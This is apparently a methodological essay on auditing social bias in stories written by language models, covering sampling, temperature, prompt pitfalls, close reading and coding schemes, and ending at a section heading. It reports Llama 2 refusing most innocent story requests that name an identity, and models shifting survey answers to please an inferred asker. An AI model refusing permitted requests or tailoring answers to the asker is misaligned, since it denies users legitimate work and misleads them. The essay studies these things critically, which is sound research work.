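Chat products add hidden instructions to the user's request. Wang and colleagues added publicly circulated versions of these instructions to their API requests, but the average gap in scores fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 percentage points. They used standard test questions, so the gap for stories remains unknown.

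Collecting stories from a chat website is slow. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 queries every three hours. At that rate, Finkley and colleagues' 23,800 stories would have taken about 20 days. The website's terms may also forbid automated requests. A reasonable compromise is to collect the main set through the API and, if the audit makes claims about what users see, check it against a smaller set from the website. Wang and colleagues' precautions are worth copying. They opened a new chat for each question, turned off memory and chat history, disabled web search where they could, and sent each question to both versions within seconds of each other.

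Through an API, the auditor may be able to set the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each next token. If p_i is the probability of token i at temperature 1, its probability at temperature T is

p_i^(1/T) / sum of p_j^(1/T) over all tokens j.

Suppose a model is about to name a doctor and will choose either "James", with probability 0.8, or "Mary", with probability 0.2. At temperature 0.5, the probability of "James" rises to 0.94, and near zero the model always chooses it. A low temperature can therefore make the model's more likely choice its only one. An auditor who wants to know what users get should keep the default temperature. In practice the effect may be small. Finkley and colleagues tried two or three temperatures for each model, and the shares of pronouns barely changed.

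With some newer models, the auditor can't choose the temperature. A user in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes an error message according to which only the default temperature of 1 is allowed. Braintrust, which makes tools for testing AI products, advises sending a temperature to GPT-5.1 and later models only when their reasoning is switched off. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies, warns that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the setting. An ignored setting is more dangerous than an error message, because an auditor could report a temperature that never took effect.

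### What to record

The auditor should save every story with the exact prompt, any system instructions, the settings, the date, the means of access and the most specific model name available. Wang and colleagues used "gpt-5.4-2026-03-05", which includes a date, but also "gpt-5.3-chat-latest", which doesn't identify a fixed version. Companies often update models without announcing it, so even a precise name may not be enough to repeat the audit later.

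The record should include refusals too. Rettberg and Wigers cite researchers who found that Gemini refused to write stories about Black people. Suppose a model answers all 100 requests about white women but refuses 40 of 100 about Black women, and half of the stories it writes about each group end with a new start. The two sets of stories look equal, but 50 of the requests about white women produce such an ending, compared with 30 of those about Black women.

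### Choosing a baseline: the talking animals

Finkley and colleagues had models complete a line in which an animal announces that it must go somewhere and then arrives. They paired each of seven animals with each of four destinations and repeated each combination 50 times at each temperature. Across all the stories, the models made the animal male about as often as people did, but female far less often.

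A reader could not see the shortage of female animals from a single story. In one, OLMo 3 has a pig go to the river, where "it gazed at the rippling waters and sighed contentedly", which is unobjectionable on its own. Ten stories would not be enough either, because ten random stories would contain no female animal about 80% of the time at the models' rate of 2.2% and 24% of the time at the human rate of 13.4%.

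The human completions come from a survey by The Pudding in which the animal always went to the river. In the models' stories, some animals went to a farm, a kitchen or a store instead, so Finkley and colleagues also compared the river stories alone.

| River stories | Female | Male | "It", "they" or no pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models | 2.8% | 31.6% | 65.6% |
| People | 13.4% | 39.9% | 46.7% |

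In this fairer comparison, the models give the animal a gender less often than people do. They make it male about a fifth less often, where the earlier comparison showed little difference, and female about four-fifths less often.

Finkley and colleagues count this avoidance of gender as a problem because the male characters remain while the female ones nearly disappear, so readers rarely see a female character in the leading role. This is their answer to the defense that an animal without a gender excludes nobody. They also see little gain for non-binary characters, since the models almost never used "they" for a single animal.

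The results for individual animals support their view. Of the seven animals, people made the cat female most often. At the river, the models left 88.6% of cats without a gender, while people left 52.7%. For dogs, the models did this less often than people, at 35.9% compared with 43.3%. Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers' attempts to reduce bias caused the pattern, but they did not test this.

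The two samples differ in other ways. The people were readers of The Pudding, recruited through social media and email with a chance to win merchandise. Among those who gave their gender, 578 were women, 413 men and 46 non-binary. They read that the survey was repeating a 1980s study of "our predictive tendencies" and were asked what the animal did, which kept their minds off gender. The models received no such introduction. The models also varied widely around their average, with male shares across all settings ranging from 11.5% for OLMo 3 to 65.2% for GPT-5.1. The female share was more consistently low, at no more than 3.8% for any model.

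Published books provide another baseline. The Pudding examined about 300 popular picture books and found that, of the more than 800 animals given a pronoun or gendered title in the text, 66.1% were male and 31.3% female. Comparing models with the survey shows whether they exaggerate a habit that people already have. For a parent who wants to know whether generated stories will contain fewer heroines than published ones, the books are a more useful comparison. Neither baseline is a standard of fairness, because both favor male animals.

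### How many stories to collect

An auditor needs fewer stories to notice a plot than to compare how often two groups get it. If a plot occurs in a share p of all stories, the chance of seeing it at least once among n stories is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

For a plot that occurs 2% of the time, 50 stories give a chance of 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%.

| How often the plot occurs | Chance with 10 stories | Chance with 50 stories | Chance with 150 stories |
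|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 95% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | over 99% |
| 30% | 97% | over 99% | over 99% |

Rettberg and Wigers found that after the first ten stories from a country, the same types of content kept recurring, which qualitative researchers call saturation. Ten stories will almost certainly include a plot that occurs 30% of the time but will probably miss one that occurs 5% of the time. *Open-ended interview questions and saturation* describes the same limit in interview studies, where small samples capture only the most common themes. If a plot never appears in 50 stories, its rate could still be almost 6%, at 95% confidence.

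Comparing two groups takes more. Suppose heroines start a new life in 50% of a model's stories about white women and 30% of its stories about Black women. The auditor wants an 80% chance, called the power of the test, of getting a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level. The number of stories she needs per group is

n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²,

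where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and m is their average. The constant 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. Here m is 0.4, the two terms in the brackets are 1.36 and 0.57, and n = 1.93² / 0.2², or about 93 stories per group. With 50 per group, she would detect the difference only about half the time. Smaller differences need far more stories, and telling 35% from 45% takes about 376 per group.

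The formula assumes that the stories are independent. Ten stories about one woman called Ebony provide less evidence about Black women than ten stories with ten different names, because something about that one name may affect them all. The formula also assumes a single comparison. An auditor who compares 20 features at the 5% level should expect about one false alarm even if the groups don't differ. Abeliuk and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the measures before seeing the results. Since generating stories takes much less work than reading them, the auditor can collect more than she needs and draw a random sample to read.

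### How prompts go wrong

The most obvious mistake is to put the stereotype into the prompt. If an auditor asks for a story about a resilient Black woman, she can't report that the model portrays Black women as resilient.

A prompt can also shift the results in the opposite direction by revealing what the test is about. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) had six models choose pronouns for people with physical attributes such as long hair or a mustache. They varied whether the prompt mentioned gender and whether it contained a test-like instruction. They measured the effect by adding up the absolute changes in the shares of "he", "she" and "they" and halving the total. If the shares went from 60%, 20% and 20% to 30%, 20% and 50%, the shift would be 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The shift averaged about 0.5 for most of the models.

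When Gao and Kreiss made small changes to prompts from earlier studies, the measured bias often shifted or reversed. Prompts that looked more like tests generally produced more "they" and less "he". The study tested pronouns in short prompts, so the effect on whole stories could be larger or smaller. Still, a story prompt shouldn't mention bias or research, or ask for balance, unless the auditor is testing that wording's effect.

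An auditor can also change two things at once by accident. In the animal stories, the male share was 31.6% at the river and 45.8% at the store. An auditor who set all the bear stories at the river and all the dog stories at the store could mistake an effect of the setting for a difference between the animals. Dates can cause the same confusion. Rettberg and Wigers generated their national stories in mid-January 2025 and the ones without a nationality on February 25. If OpenAI had updated the model in between, a difference between the two sets could have come from the update. Sending the requests for all groups in random order over the same days avoids this problem.

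Finally, the answers may depend on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models survey questions that divide Democrats and Republicans. When the asker gave no introduction, 70–77% of each model's answers were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans'. When the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, this share fell to 14–43%. The answers changed much less when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat. Törnberg and Schimmel also asked the models to describe the likely asker of a question with no introduction, and 94% of the replies mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic, often because of the multiple-choice format. These replies may not reflect what produced the survey answers.

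The effect may not be the same size in fiction, because an ordinary request for a story looks much less like a survey. An auditor can check by repeating part of the collection with a sentence about the user, such as "I'm a teacher" or "I'm a grandfather", added to the prompts for both groups. If the difference between the groups varies with the description of the user, she should report the range instead of a single figure.

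## Reading a small set of stories closely

After collecting the stories, an auditor has to turn what she notices in them into a claim that someone else can check. Bonil and colleagues set out five steps for doing this, based on Pêcheux's discourse analysis.

The researchers became interested because schoolchildren were using ChatGPT uncritically. They tested it on a genre from the syllabus by asking for a short story about a bank robbery. When they then asked what the characters might look like, ChatGPT described three men with dark or tanned skin and a light-skinned woman whose appearance would "contrast with criminal activity", although the request had not mentioned race.

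For the main study, the researchers typed "Write a short story about a Black woman" or the same request for a white woman into public chat websites, in Portuguese and in English. They kept 82 stories, 48 of them in Portuguese. Meta's Llama 3 wrote 14, the Brazilian model Sabiá 30 and versions of GPT 38. The paper counts seven model versions, but it lists three versions of Sabiá in the introduction and two in a footnote. One version in the footnote is GPT-4o with Canvas, an editing window beside the chat.

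### From a passage to an interpretation

Analysts begin by reading everything and writing down their first impressions. For the sentence about Ana, an analyst might note "strength, slavery, everyone admires her", and for the passage about Emily, "leaves office, finds art, happy". At this stage, these notes are only hunches about where to look.

Next, the reader extracts passages that relate to the themes she has noticed. Bonil and colleagues call these discursive sequences and define them as stretches of text, longer than a sentence, with a coherent theme. They did not apply this definition strictly. Emily's sequence has six sentences, from her decision to leave the office to her feeling like a complete person, but Ana's is a single sentence, and another is only the title of a chat, "Black Woman Inspires Hope". A bigger problem is that the reader may pick passages because they fit her first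 impressions. She can guard against this by also extracting passages that don't fit.

The analyst should read the stories in their original language. In the English translation, Ana inherits her strength from "her ancestors", but the Portuguese has "suas ancestrais", a feminine form that shows the ancestors are women. This connects Ana to the grandmothers in several of the other stories about Black women.

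The third step is to compare passages across stories, models and languages. Sabiá-2 wrote Ana's story and Llama 3 wrote Emily's, so a difference between them could come from the models. Clara, a white woman, is a better match for Ana because Sabiá-2 wrote both stories in May 2024. Clara has a quiet moment of connection with the life around her and feels grateful for the chance to live each day with a new perspective, but no ancestors appear in her passage.

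Ancestors appear in both groups' stories, so it is partly right to read family history as a stock ingredient of short stories that has nothing to do with race. But the heroines' grandmothers play different roles in two English stories from GPT-4o. Eleanor, who is white, leaves a library with a letter and promises to remember a love that her grandmother had kept hidden. Amara, who is Black, feels her grandmother's strength and speaks "for the generations before her and the ones to come". Comparing the two improves the interpretation by locating the difference in what each heroine inherits, which is a private memory for Eleanor and a people to speak for in Amara's case.

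Eliza, a white heroine, leaves a chaotic city for a small town by the sea and finds "a new beginning" there, which supports Bonil and colleagues' claim that white women get to start over. But Amina, who is Black, leaves her fishing village at eighteen and becomes a tailor in Lagos, which is arguably a new start too. Bonil and colleagues quote her story as an example of inspiration, because she wants to show her younger cousins and the village girls that the world has room for their ambitions. They don't discuss whether it counts against their claim. That depends on whether starting over only means leaving one life for another or also requires the heroine to do it for herself.

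In the fourth step, the reader chooses reference passages to represent meanings that recur in the stories. For Black women, Ana's sentence represents ancestry, Yara, whose capoeira will inspire future generations in Salvador, represents inspiration, and an Ana who faces down white people throwing stones at her represents resilience. For white women, Emily represents self-discovery and new beginnings, and Emma, who feels that she belongs to a place and to herself, represents belonging. Bonil and colleagues give no rule for choosing one passage over another, and they use the lines about Eliza's new beginning to illustrate both self-discovery and belonging.

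The last step relates the reference passages to wider discourses. Pêcheux's term "discursive formation" means a system of rules and practices that governs what people can say on a subject and who may say it. Bonil and colleagues place Ana's sentence in a formation that defines Black women by race and by struggle against racism. Emily's passage, by contrast, presents her as free to remake her own life.

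The rival reading at this step is that Ana's story is empowering. Bonil and colleagues agree, but object that constantly repeating the theme leaves no room for privilege, power or an ordinary change of career.

Another of their interpretations is easier to dispute. In the stone-throwing passage, the attackers act "believing that their racial superiority gave them the right" to be violent. Bonil and colleagues say the model should have added a word like "supposedly", because the wording presents racial superiority as a fact. The phrase "their racial superiority" does presuppose that it exists, but the sentence reports what the attackers believe, and the narrator has just called them arrogant and prejudiced. Most readers would probably take the superiority as the attackers' delusion. An auditor who finds two readings like this should report both.

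### Claims that need a count

Bonil and colleagues write that ancestry appears in "almost all" the stories about Black women, that most of the stories center on strength and resistance, and that Black heroines rarely start over. They don't report how many stories each theme appears in, or how many of the 82 stories were about each group. The 82 stories are spread over seven versions, two languages and two groups, so there are only about three per combination, a small sample for comparing models or languages.

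If the stories were evenly divided, 41 per group would give 80% power to detect a difference when a plot occurs in 50% of one group's stories and 20% of the other's. So a contrast as strong as the one they describe should show up in a simple tally.

They answer that they wanted to see how the wording of the stories builds a bias, not to count, and they leave measurement to the many studies that already do it. They cite the methodologist Joseph Maxwell, who holds that validity belongs to the inferences drawn from data and not to a method, and they argue that different analysts may reasonably read the same story differently. One linguist did most of the analysis, and a team of linguists and computer scientists then discussed whether the linguist's interpretations were plausible. Researchers disagree about whether such work also needs agreement statistics. Maxwell's argument defends the reading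 of Eleanor's letter well, but it doesn't support "almost all", which is a claim about frequency that anyone could check by going through the stories again.

They also could not see or control settings such as temperature. They chose the chat websites to get what users without technical training would get, and they limit their conclusions to these stories and models. *Clustering Discourses*, the follow-up by Bonil, Gondim and colleagues, fixed the settings, used 2,100 stories and had three analysts.

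The wording of the prompt may also explain the contrast. "A story about a Black woman" can sound like a request for a story about being Black, especially in Portuguese, since Bonil and colleagues consider "negra" more closely tied to political movements than the English "black". The Portuguese word can't be the whole explanation, because the contrast also appears in the English stories. But both prompts name the heroine's race.

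*Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) offers some independent support from a different task, summarizing life narratives. Word counts showed that the models' summaries emphasized work more for Black women and leisure more for white women. The researchers interpret the greater emphasis on work as an emphasis on hardship.

Newer models seem to write similar stories when only a name suggests race. For *Insidious by Design*, McKenna and Tshuma (2026) collected 96 stories from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot between September 2025 and February 2026. They used twelve names common in South Africa and two openings, in which the character either gets out of bed or collects a school-leaving certificate. Characters with Black African names tended to live in or near townships, with little money and a family that had made sacrifices for them. Characters with Afrikaans men's names had university places and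 plans.

The article's main example compares Mthokozisi, who touches a notebook of hopes and whispers encouragement to himself in isiZulu, with Schalk, whose timeline runs from tonight's celebration to joining the engineering society in February. But Mthokozisi seems to be getting out of bed, while Schalk seems to have just collected his certificate, which gives a school-leaver an obvious reason to make plans. A fair comparison would use two characters with the same opening, and the article gives no counts to show how large the difference is in that case.

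McKenna and Tshuma also show how much an uncontrolled setting can change a story. ChatGPT at first put a character called Sioux McKenna in an apartment overlooking Central Park, with a mysterious man and a cryptic text message. When McKenna sent the same prompt from her own account, the character became a researcher in Makhanda who drinks rooibos tea and thinks about a seminar.

### Asking a model to find its own bias

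After their analysis, Bonil and colleagues tested whether the models could find the same problems. They asked the models "Is there any bias in the text?" and then told them to rewrite the text to remove any bias.

GPT-4o with Canvas examined the story of Amina, who stands on her grandmother's porch in the breeze from the Atlantic. It suggested that "Atlantic" might be a bias because readers unfamiliar with that coast could find the story harder to relate to. It also flagged the contrast between the "bustling city" and the village's "dusty roads" because it might imply that cities are better. A revised version omits both phrases and the name of Lagos. The model then flagged "beyond reach from her small village" in the revision as possibly unfair to rural life.

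The rewritten story was vaguer, but its heroine's role stayed the same. It kept, word for word, the sentence in which Amina wants to be an example to her cousins and the village girls. Bonil and colleagues had picked out that sentence as typical of how the models portray Black women.

The test was harder than it looks, though, because a model that sees only Amina's story cannot know that white heroines get different ones. The question also encourages the model to find something. A fairer test would show the model a set of stories about each group and ask how the sets differ, and would include some pairs that do not differ. The paper gives examples from only one story and does not report how often the models failed.

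Later work on other tasks suggests that detecting a bias and correcting it are separate problems. *Self-Debias* (2026) describes experiments that inserted one biased step into a model's reasoning about benchmark questions. Even when the model reconsidered, it usually kept the conclusion the biased step had led to. A more structured approach may work better. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) used models' own explanations of bias to change the stories they wrote. Words such as "implemented", "optimized" and "led" then became common in descriptions of the main characters.

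A story can also reject a stereotype while still relying on it. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026) gives the example of a picture story whose narration says that "a person eats vegetables regardless of one's shape", and warns that such denials can leave stereotyped visual cues in place. A reader should therefore record what happens to the characters separately from what the narrator says about equality.

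### Defaults, silences and refusals

Bonil and colleagues mostly interpret what the stories contain. Devinney, Björklund and Björklund (2024), in *We Don't Talk About That*, pay more attention to what a model assumes when the prompt leaves details unspecified, and to what it doesn't write about at all. They used Llama 2 in English and GPT-SW3, a model for Nordic languages, in Swedish. They filled 51 templates, such as "Write a story about … going shopping", with either an unspecified person ("someone") or one of 41 descriptions, such as "a Muslim woman".

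For the close reading on gender, a program selected the 25 texts most strongly linked to each of the feminine, masculine and nonbinary topics. Readers then examined every text for its objects, places and activities, its descriptions of people and their bodies, its recurring narratives, and its stereotypes.

The three authors each read the English texts that matched their own gender identity, because a reader may miss stereotypes she has never had to live with. This probably made them more perceptive, but it also meant that only one person read each set. If the nonbinary texts seem more stereotyped than the masculine ones, it could be because their reader was more alert. The authors compared their findings as a group, but having each of them also read a few texts from the other sets would have shown whether such differences came from the texts or the readers.

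In the English texts, trans women worried about acceptance and harassment, while other women worried about things like presentations at work. The texts often described trans women's looks but rarely those of other women. Trans characters also tended to become inspiring reminders to be true to oneself, a role similar to the one Yara and Amina play in the stories about Black women.

The masculine texts were mostly about weddings and parties, though Devinney and colleagues warn that this link may be an accident of their templates. Such an accident would not explain why every couple in those texts was a bride and a groom. The texts also typically described the bride's beauty but not the groom's appearance.

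Devinney and colleagues found that when the prompt said only "a person", the character was usually white, straight, cisgender (not transgender) and Christian. Llama 2 more often made the character a woman, which is contrary to the usual pattern. "Sarah" and "John" were by far the most common names from both models, including the Swedish one.

Refusals are another kind of silence. Llama 2 refused 3.9% of the prompts about an unspecified person and 55.4% of those that named an identity, including 9.8% for "a man" and 92.2% for "a white Christian". Devinney and colleagues argue that refusing an innocent request treats the identity as risky or shameful, and can insult a user who asks for a story about someone like herself.

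Where prompts combined race and gender, the model refused more often for white people than for Black people. Devinney and colleagues suggest that majority identities so often go unmentioned that naming one draws attention to identity as a topic. Alternatively, the word "white" may have made an innocent prompt look like the racist requests that safety training had taught the model to decline. The refusal rates can't distinguish between these explanations.

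GPT-SW3 refused far less often, so Devinney and colleagues could compare Swedish texts about Black, white and Arab characters, with 900 texts for each group. They searched for words typical of one group and found racial slurs and "terrorist". When they read the texts containing these words, they found that in every case another character was using the word to insult the main character.

They then searched for words such as "knife" and "pistol" and read the violent stories to see who attacked whom. Among stories that did not explicitly give both parties the same race, the main character was the attacker in 78 of 93 stories about Black characters, 60 of 93 about white characters and 31 of 45 about Arab characters. In 64% of the violent stories about white characters, the text identified the other party as Black. Both models are now old and fairly small, so these rates are weak evidence about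 current systems. The method still works, since a keyword search narrows 2,700 texts to a number that someone can read.

### The grammar of who acts

A reader who suspects that stories portray one group as more passive can check sentence by sentence. *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?* (2026) summarizes a common method, transitivity analysis, which sorts verbs by the kind of process they describe. Material processes are actions, mental ones are thinking and knowing, and verbal ones are speaking. Linguists also classify being and having as relational processes. The analyst notes who does each thing and to whom, and where a noun such as "empowerment" hides who did what. The results describe grammar and do not settle who has power.

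In the sentence about Ana, everyone knows her, she has inherited her traits, and her ancestors faced slavery. Only her ancestors act. Emily is the subject of nearly every verb in her passage, where she decides, studies, sells and expresses herself. This contrast supports the earlier interpretation, and another reader can check it quickly. But the evidence about Ana comes from a single sentence, and she does act in the stone-throwing passage, where she answers her attackers, so a comparison of agency has to cover whole stories.

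A story that Shieh and colleagues collected from ChatGPT shows the pattern between characters. The prompt specified an American social worker who specializes in advocacy and crisis response. The model wrote about Alice, who drives through a snowstorm, delivers food, fights bureaucracy and secures funding. Her clients, mostly from the Navajo Nation, "dwelled" in remote areas, and one family is stranded, but they do nothing else. The prompt accounts for part of this inequality, but the clients' background and passivity came from the model.

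In *Dismantling the Discursive Representation of Women in AI-Generated Life-Changing Narratives*, Sudajit-apa (2025) applied this kind of analysis to 40 articles that GPT-3.5 wrote in the style of women's magazines. As main verbs, "be" and "have" made up 1.74% and 0.70% of the words, while the most frequent action verb, "create", made up 0.54%. "Create" rarely described anything concrete. For example, women in the articles create "a tapestry of resilience" or a world that celebrates authenticity. Strong women help weaker ones, and the words "man" and "men" never appear. Sudajit-apa concludes that the articles praise women as leaders but don't show them leading.

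The observation about "create" is convincing because readers can see in the examples that nothing gets made. The frequencies of "be" and "have" are weaker evidence, since both verbs are common in almost any English text. Without matching articles about men, or articles by human writers, we can't tell whether the vagueness is specific to articles about women or typical of inspirational magazine prose. The prompts also supplied some of the content. One asked for an article about the actress Angela Bassett, "a black woman" who "has been through life struggles". Sudajit-apa describes the study as exploratory rather than comparative.

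Reading for roles can reveal a pattern that neither grammar nor a count of heroines would show. In *A Close Reading Approach to Gender Narrative Biases in AI-Generated Stories*, Raffini, Macori and colleagues (2025) used the same reading form for 15 stories from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The prompt required a main character, a villain, a helper, a desired character and a dispatcher, who sends the hero on the quest. All the villains were men, most helpers were men, and every male main character had a male helper, even though women were the main character in 73% of the stories. With five stories per model, only the result for the villains is strong enough to accept without more data, and it can be read as unfair to men or as a sign that women are denied dangerous roles.

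## Coding characters, plots and endings

Bonil and colleagues left open whether Amina, the tailor in Lagos, gets a new start. An auditor who wants to count new starts has to decide this case and all similar ones in the same way, and she records her decisions in the codebook.

### From an impression to a definition

The analyst first chooses the unit to code, which can be a passage, a character or a whole story. She can code descriptions and remarks by passage and roles by character, but endings usually require the whole story. The unit also determines what a percentage means. If half of the stories about older women contain a helper, the pattern is widespread, but if half of the minor characters in those stories are helpers, most of them could come from a few stories with many nurses.

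Some codes come from reading the stories. An auditor who has written "strength from ancestors" beside a dozen of them can turn that note into a code. She can also take codes from theory or earlier studies, which makes her results easier to compare with that work. A code for who solves the problem would have been useful for Ana's story, but an auditor who used only that code would have missed the ancestors.

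Each code then needs a definition and some cases. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), which deals with codes for what tutors do, uses entries that include borderline cases on both sides of the line. In the same format, an entry for "starts a new life" might read:

- Definition: by the end, the main character has chosen to exchange one job, home or relationship for a different way of living.
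- Clearly counts: Emily leaves her office job and takes up art.
- Only just counts: Amina leaves her village and becomes a tailor. She hopes to inspire the village girls, but the definition doesn't ask about motives.
- Comes close but doesn't count: Eleanor leaves a library with her grandmother's letter and promises to remember what it revealed. Her outlook may change, but her way of living doesn't.
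- Clearly doesn't count: a baker saves her shop and carries on as before.

A stricter rule about motives would exclude Amina and lower the count for Black heroines. The auditor should choose between these rules before she knows how many stories each would affect. If the choice changes the result, she can report the result under both rules.

When a codebook lacks a rule it needs, everyone who uses it makes the same error. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) simulates coders who label protests using a definition that should exclude violent events but doesn't. Both the human and model coders count violent events as protests. Two careful people using this codebook would agree with each other and still overcount protests.

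### Trying out the codebook

The auditor next tries the codebook on perhaps 20 or 30 stories that cover both groups and that she won't use again. Two people code them separately, compare their answers and rewrite any definition that led them to different codes. They repeat this with new stories until they no longer need new rules.

Some codes will need more rewriting than others. Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (*StoryScope*, 2026) used a model to write 304 closed questions about stories, such as whether the protagonist's choices or outside events bring about the resolution. Another model answered them for 61,608 stories by human writers and five language models. Sedaghat Payam (*Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts*, 2026) then recoded some of the model-written stories on 14 of the questions, starting from AI-assisted draft labels. The two sets of answers for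 200 stories compare as follows.

| Question | Stories with identical answers |
|---|---|
| Is the narration in the first or third person? | 85.5% |
| What is the overall shape of the plot? | 77.0% |
| How fully does the ending close the story? | 34.5% |
| Does the protagonist take the initiative or react? | 28.5% |

These percentages depend partly on how many answers each question allows, and either set of answers may be wrong. Still, agreement was very low on the question about initiative, which is the closest to the difference between Ana and Emily. When Sedaghat Payam judged that the protagonist mostly initiated the action, the model had often chosen a mixture of initiative and reaction. An auditor who uses such a code has to define how much initiative counts as "mostly".

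Disagreements like these can change a finding. Sedaghat Payam measured how much closer two models' stories are when they answer the same prompt than when they answer similar prompts. The stories were 38% closer on average using StoryScope's answers to the 14 questions, but 19% closer using the recoded answers for the same stories.

The auditor finalizes and dates the codebook after the pilot and before coding the main sample. Otherwise she could adjust a definition until the groups differ, perhaps without noticing. If an unforeseen case forces a change, she has to recode every story under the new rule and report the change.

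She should also publish the codebook. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) set out to replicate earlier studies, but most had not published their codebooks. It reconstructed the definitions from the articles, with GPT-5.5 helping to draft them.

### Six codes for a story

The codes below cover the main differences between stories like Ana's and Emily's. Each applies to the main character or to the whole story.

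| Code | Possible answers | Rule for hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Her role in an unequal scene | Dominant, subordinated, each in turn, no such scene | Go by who helps, teaches or decides, not by age or job |
| Who acts | Mostly her, mostly others, about equal | Count only steps that change what happens next, not hopes or feelings |
| Kind of conflict | Social, inward, both, neither | Trouble with people, money or institutions is social; her own doubts are inward; a storm is neither |
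| Who resolves it | Her, someone else, both, nobody | Choose the person whose decision leads to the solution, even if someone else carries it out |
| What changes by the end | Her circumstances, plans, outlook or community; nothing | Mark all that apply |
| Whether she stands for a group | Yes, no | Naming her origin isn't enough; the text must explain her by her group or make her its example |

Who acts and who resolves the conflict are coded separately because a heroine can work hard throughout a story and still need rescuing at the end. The rule about decisions also applies when a grandson explains a banking app to his grandmother before she pays her bill. The solution is coded as hers if she asked for the lesson and as his if he suggested it.

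Two of these codes resemble StoryScope questions, so their rates can be compared with published ones. Russell and colleagues found that the protagonist's choices drove the resolution in 69% of the models' stories and 46% of the human ones, while inner understanding or acceptance resolved the main events in 47% and 27%, respectively. If nearly half of the stories about white women end with inner acceptance, that may only reflect how often models end stories this way in general. The StoryScope stories average almost 5,000 words, so the rates for very short stories could differ.

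### Two stories with the same words

Suppose one prompt asks for a story about a Syrian woman who runs a bakery in Denmark, and a matched prompt asks for one about a Danish woman who does the same. Both stories are invented, and each has 53 words.

> Samira's bakery was losing money, and she was afraid it would close. Her neighbor Lars made a bold plan. He taught her his grandmother's rye bread and led her to the market, where it sold out. Samira thanked Lars with joy. She was strong, he said, like all the women of her country.

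> Anna's bakery was losing money, and her neighbor Lars was afraid it would close. Anna made a bold plan. She taught him her grandmother's rye bread and led him to the market, where it sold out. Lars thanked Anna with joy. She was strong, he said, and ready to open a second shop.

An auditor's list of agency words might include "bold", "plan", "taught", "led" and "strong". Each story contains all five once, a rate of 94 per 1,000 words. A list of warmth words with "thanked" and "joy" finds two matches in each, or 38 per 1,000. Both log-rate ratios are zero. The codes give a different result:

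| Code | Samira's story | Anna's story |
|---|---|---|
| Her role in an unequal scene | Subordinated | Dominant |
| Who acts | Mostly others | Mostly her |
| Kind of conflict | Social | Social |
| Who resolves it | Someone else | Her |
| What changes by the end | Her circumstances | Her circumstances and plans |
| Whether she stands for a group | Yes | No |

Lars thought of the plan that resolves Samira's conflict, and even the recipe comes from his family. Without the rule about decisions, a coder might still have answered "both" for who resolves it, since Samira presumably bakes the bread.

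Counting how often each gender appears doesn't reveal the difference either. In *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes*, Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues (2025) scored 148,082 children's stories with a list of 14,255 gendered words. They subtracted the female share of these words from the male share, so a negative score means that female words predominate. The formula gives −0.33 for Samira's bakery story and −0.23 for Anna's when applied to every name, pronoun and gendered noun. Samira's story therefore scores as more female, although a man runs everything in it. The score is a reasonable measure of how much each gender is present, which is what Masoudian and colleagues wanted, but it doesn't measure the roles characters play.

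If the model wrote hundreds of such pairs, a search for distinctive words would probably find "country" in the Syrian women's stories and "second" in the Danish women's. Those words come from the last sentences of the stories, so they would lead an auditor to the remark about Samira's people, but not to the question of who made the plan.

### The role schemes of Propp and Greimas

The auditor could borrow a scheme from narratology, the study of how narratives work, instead of writing her own codes. The best known is by the Russian scholar Vladimir Propp, who in 1928 broke Russian folktales down into 31 "functions". A function is an act defined by what it contributes to the plot, such as a villain doing harm or a hero leaving home. In an example that Rettberg and Wigers take from Propp, a tsar's daughters stay out too long, a dragon kidnaps them, three heroes set out, fight it and rescue them,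 and the tale ends with a return and a reward. Propp could write the whole tale as a line of symbols. He also distinguished seven types of character: hero, villain, donor, helper, dispatcher, false hero, and the princess or other person whom the hero seeks.

*Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) points out that Propp's functions are well suited to annotation because they are separate and work like labels. But Bod, Fisseni and colleagues (2012), in *Objectivity and Reproducibility of Proppian Narrative Annotations*, found that the character types and some of the functions were not easy to reproduce. A follow-up, *Annotating with Propp's Morphology of the Folktale* (2014), concluded from four experiments that people can learn to apply the system reliably to simple tales, but only with a lot of training.

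The system also fits other kinds of story badly. Ma, Shi and colleagues had to revise or add 15 of their 34 functions to use it on Chinese web novels (*Creative Convergence or Imitation?*, 2026). They also replaced the seven character types with just main and other characters, because the genre has so many kinds of character that the types became ambiguous. Short generated stories fit badly because too little happens in them. The bakery stories have a lack and an end to the lack, but no villain, departure, pursuit or return. Propp's scheme does identify one difference between them, since Lars acts as a donor in Samira's story and Anna doesn't need one.

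The linguist Algirdas Julien Greimas later reduced Propp's characters to six positions, which he called actants. *Mapping News Narratives Using LLMs and Narrative-Structured Text Embeddings* (2024) describes a Subject that desires an Object, a Sender that conveys the Object to a Receiver, and a Helper and an Opponent that act on the Subject. *Kleisli semantics and hypergraph composition for Greimasian narrative programs* (2026) explains that one character can fill several positions or move between them, because the positions are not people.

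In a story with two characters, this flexibility gives the coder little guidance. Samira and Anna are both Subjects, the Object is a bakery that survives, and nobody is the Opponent. Lars can be the Helper in both stories, although he makes all the decisions in one and follows instructions in the other. Greimas's Helper serves the Subject's quest, but in an unequal scene the person who gives help is often in charge. An auditor interested in power therefore needs to code power directly.

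Propp's character types are still useful when stories have a quest and a conflict. Raffini and colleagues built five of his seven types into their prompt, which let them see that every villain was a man.

### What community members notice

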